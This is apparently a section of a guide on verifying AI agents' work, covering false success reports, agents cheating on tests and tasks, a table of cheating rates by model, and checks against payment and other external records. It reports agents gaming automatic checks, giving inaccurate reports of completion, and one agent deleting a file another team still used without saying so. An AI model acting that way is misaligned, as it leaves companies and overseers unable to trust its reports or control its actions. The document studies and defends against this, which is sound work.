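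*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied "false success", in which an agent says it has completed a task but the system's records show otherwise. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, false success made up 75.8% of failures among agents designed to announce when they had finished. AI graders missed many of these failures because they treated a confident closing message or a long series of actions as evidence that the work was done. False success was more common on easier tasks, where agents claimed completion after little exploration. This matters to companies because they usually automate easy work first.

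Some researchers look for warning signs in how the agent worked:

- *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tested agents that extract facts from technical datasheets. The researchers planted 50 failures in which the final value was right but the agent had lacked the tools to find or cross-check it. Scoring the answers caught none of the 50, while checking which tools the agent had used caught them all. However, the planted faults were exactly what the check looked for, and an agent that used its tools on the wrong document would have passed.
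- *Confident and Wrong* (2026) analysed 1,000 runs by coding agents, five for each combination of model and task. On some tasks an agent submitted a fix every time and was wrong every time, usually with much the same fix. Shorter runs went with more of these failures, but the correlation (−0.26) is too weak to condemn any single run.
- *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) treats the problem as anomaly detection, which means looking for runs that depart from the usual pattern, for example because an agent chose the wrong tool.

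Two common safeguards can miss repeated wrong fixes like those in *Confident and Wrong*. Running an agent several times and accepting the most frequent answer won't help if the agent makes the same mistake each time. Anomaly detection may not help either, because a mistake that the agent always makes is part of its usual pattern.

### The agent's own report

Asking an agent whether it succeeded is the simplest check, but its answer is weak evidence. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

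The security company Gray Swan began publishing a broader comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table shows five of the 20 models. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
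|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Faisal reports an example in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The agent could truthfully have said it had freed the space.

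The differences between the best models are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. The scenarios aren't a sample of any company's work, so a buyer can't assume that an agent will cheat its customers at the same rate. But the results do show that the choice of model matters a great deal.

Cheating can greatly inflate an agent's success rate. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed the automatic check on 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Explicit warnings reduced cheating but didn't end it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and 33% cheated in the first round. If a company makes passing the automatic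 check an agent's goal, the agent may therefore cheat more and score higher.

False reports also occur in everyday use. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 sessions with coding agents, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. Because this percentage covers only those episodes, it doesn't show how often agents' reports are false overall. Anthropic has acknowledged that its model Opus 5 can pass on claims from agents working under it without checking them.

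### Cheating, honest error and missed instructions

A false report doesn't always mean the agent cheated. In one test environment from *why do models task game*, a coding agent has to make a chart appear in under 150 milliseconds and still look right. A script can measure both, but the automatic checks don't run it. The agent cheats if it marks the work as ready when it doesn't meet the requirements.

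Suppose the chart takes 180 milliseconds. If the agent runs the script, sees the result and marks the work as ready anyway, it has cheated. If it mistakenly runs the script on an old version of the chart and gets 140, it has made an honest error. If it was told to run the script and never did, it has missed an instruction. The final message could be identical in all three cases, so a reviewer would need the log of the agent's actions to tell them apart.

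*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI had GPT-6 Astra evaluate other models. Astra set their limit on text length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. In what looks like an honest error, it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models rather than a flaw in its own set-up.

Even the log doesn't always show why an agent wrongly reported success. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) found that some agents operating in a physical or simulated space reported success after making no progress. Their behaviour could mean that they misjudged the situation or that they report success as a default way to end a task.

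An agent that cheats needs a better check or a different model, while one that makes honest errors may need better information or tools. A fixed rule can carry out a step that an agent keeps missing, as Vivint and Salesforce found with the unsent surveys.

### Checks against external records

A company can avoid relying on the agent's word by using a record that the agent didn't write. With a refund, there are several points at which to look:

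1. The agent tells the customer that it has issued the refund.
2. The agent's log shows that it sent a request to the payment system.
3. The payment system accepts the request.
4. The money reaches the customer's account.

An agent can make the statement without sending a request. The payment system can reject a request because the amount is wrong, and an accepted refund can bounce because the customer has closed the account. Checking the fourth point catches all of these failures, although the company has to wait a few days for the payment to settle.

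Software can check every refund the agent promised against the payment records by matching order numbers and amounts. If the agent promised 500 refunds in a week and 480 of them arrived, reviewers need to examine only the other 20. The software should also check every refund paid against the agent's promises, to find refunds that the agent issued twice or never mentioned. Unlike an AI grader, a payment record is unaffected by how confidently the agent writes. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* identified false success on AppWorld by comparing the agents' claims with the state of the apps' databases.

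The record used to check an agent has to be independent of the information the agent used. If an order system gives the agent the wrong delivery date, comparing the agent's answer with that system won't reveal the error, but comparing it with the courier's records might. A payment record can't show whether the customer was entitled to the money, so a person or a grader still has to compare the case with the policy. They also have to review advice, because if an agent wrongly tells a customer that the warranty doesn't cover a fault, there may be no transaction to check.

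Some facts appear in neither the transcript nor the company's other records. The customer with the broken kettle may have left out something that would have changed the answer, such as that the kettle was a gift for someone in another country. The company could learn this only by asking the customer.
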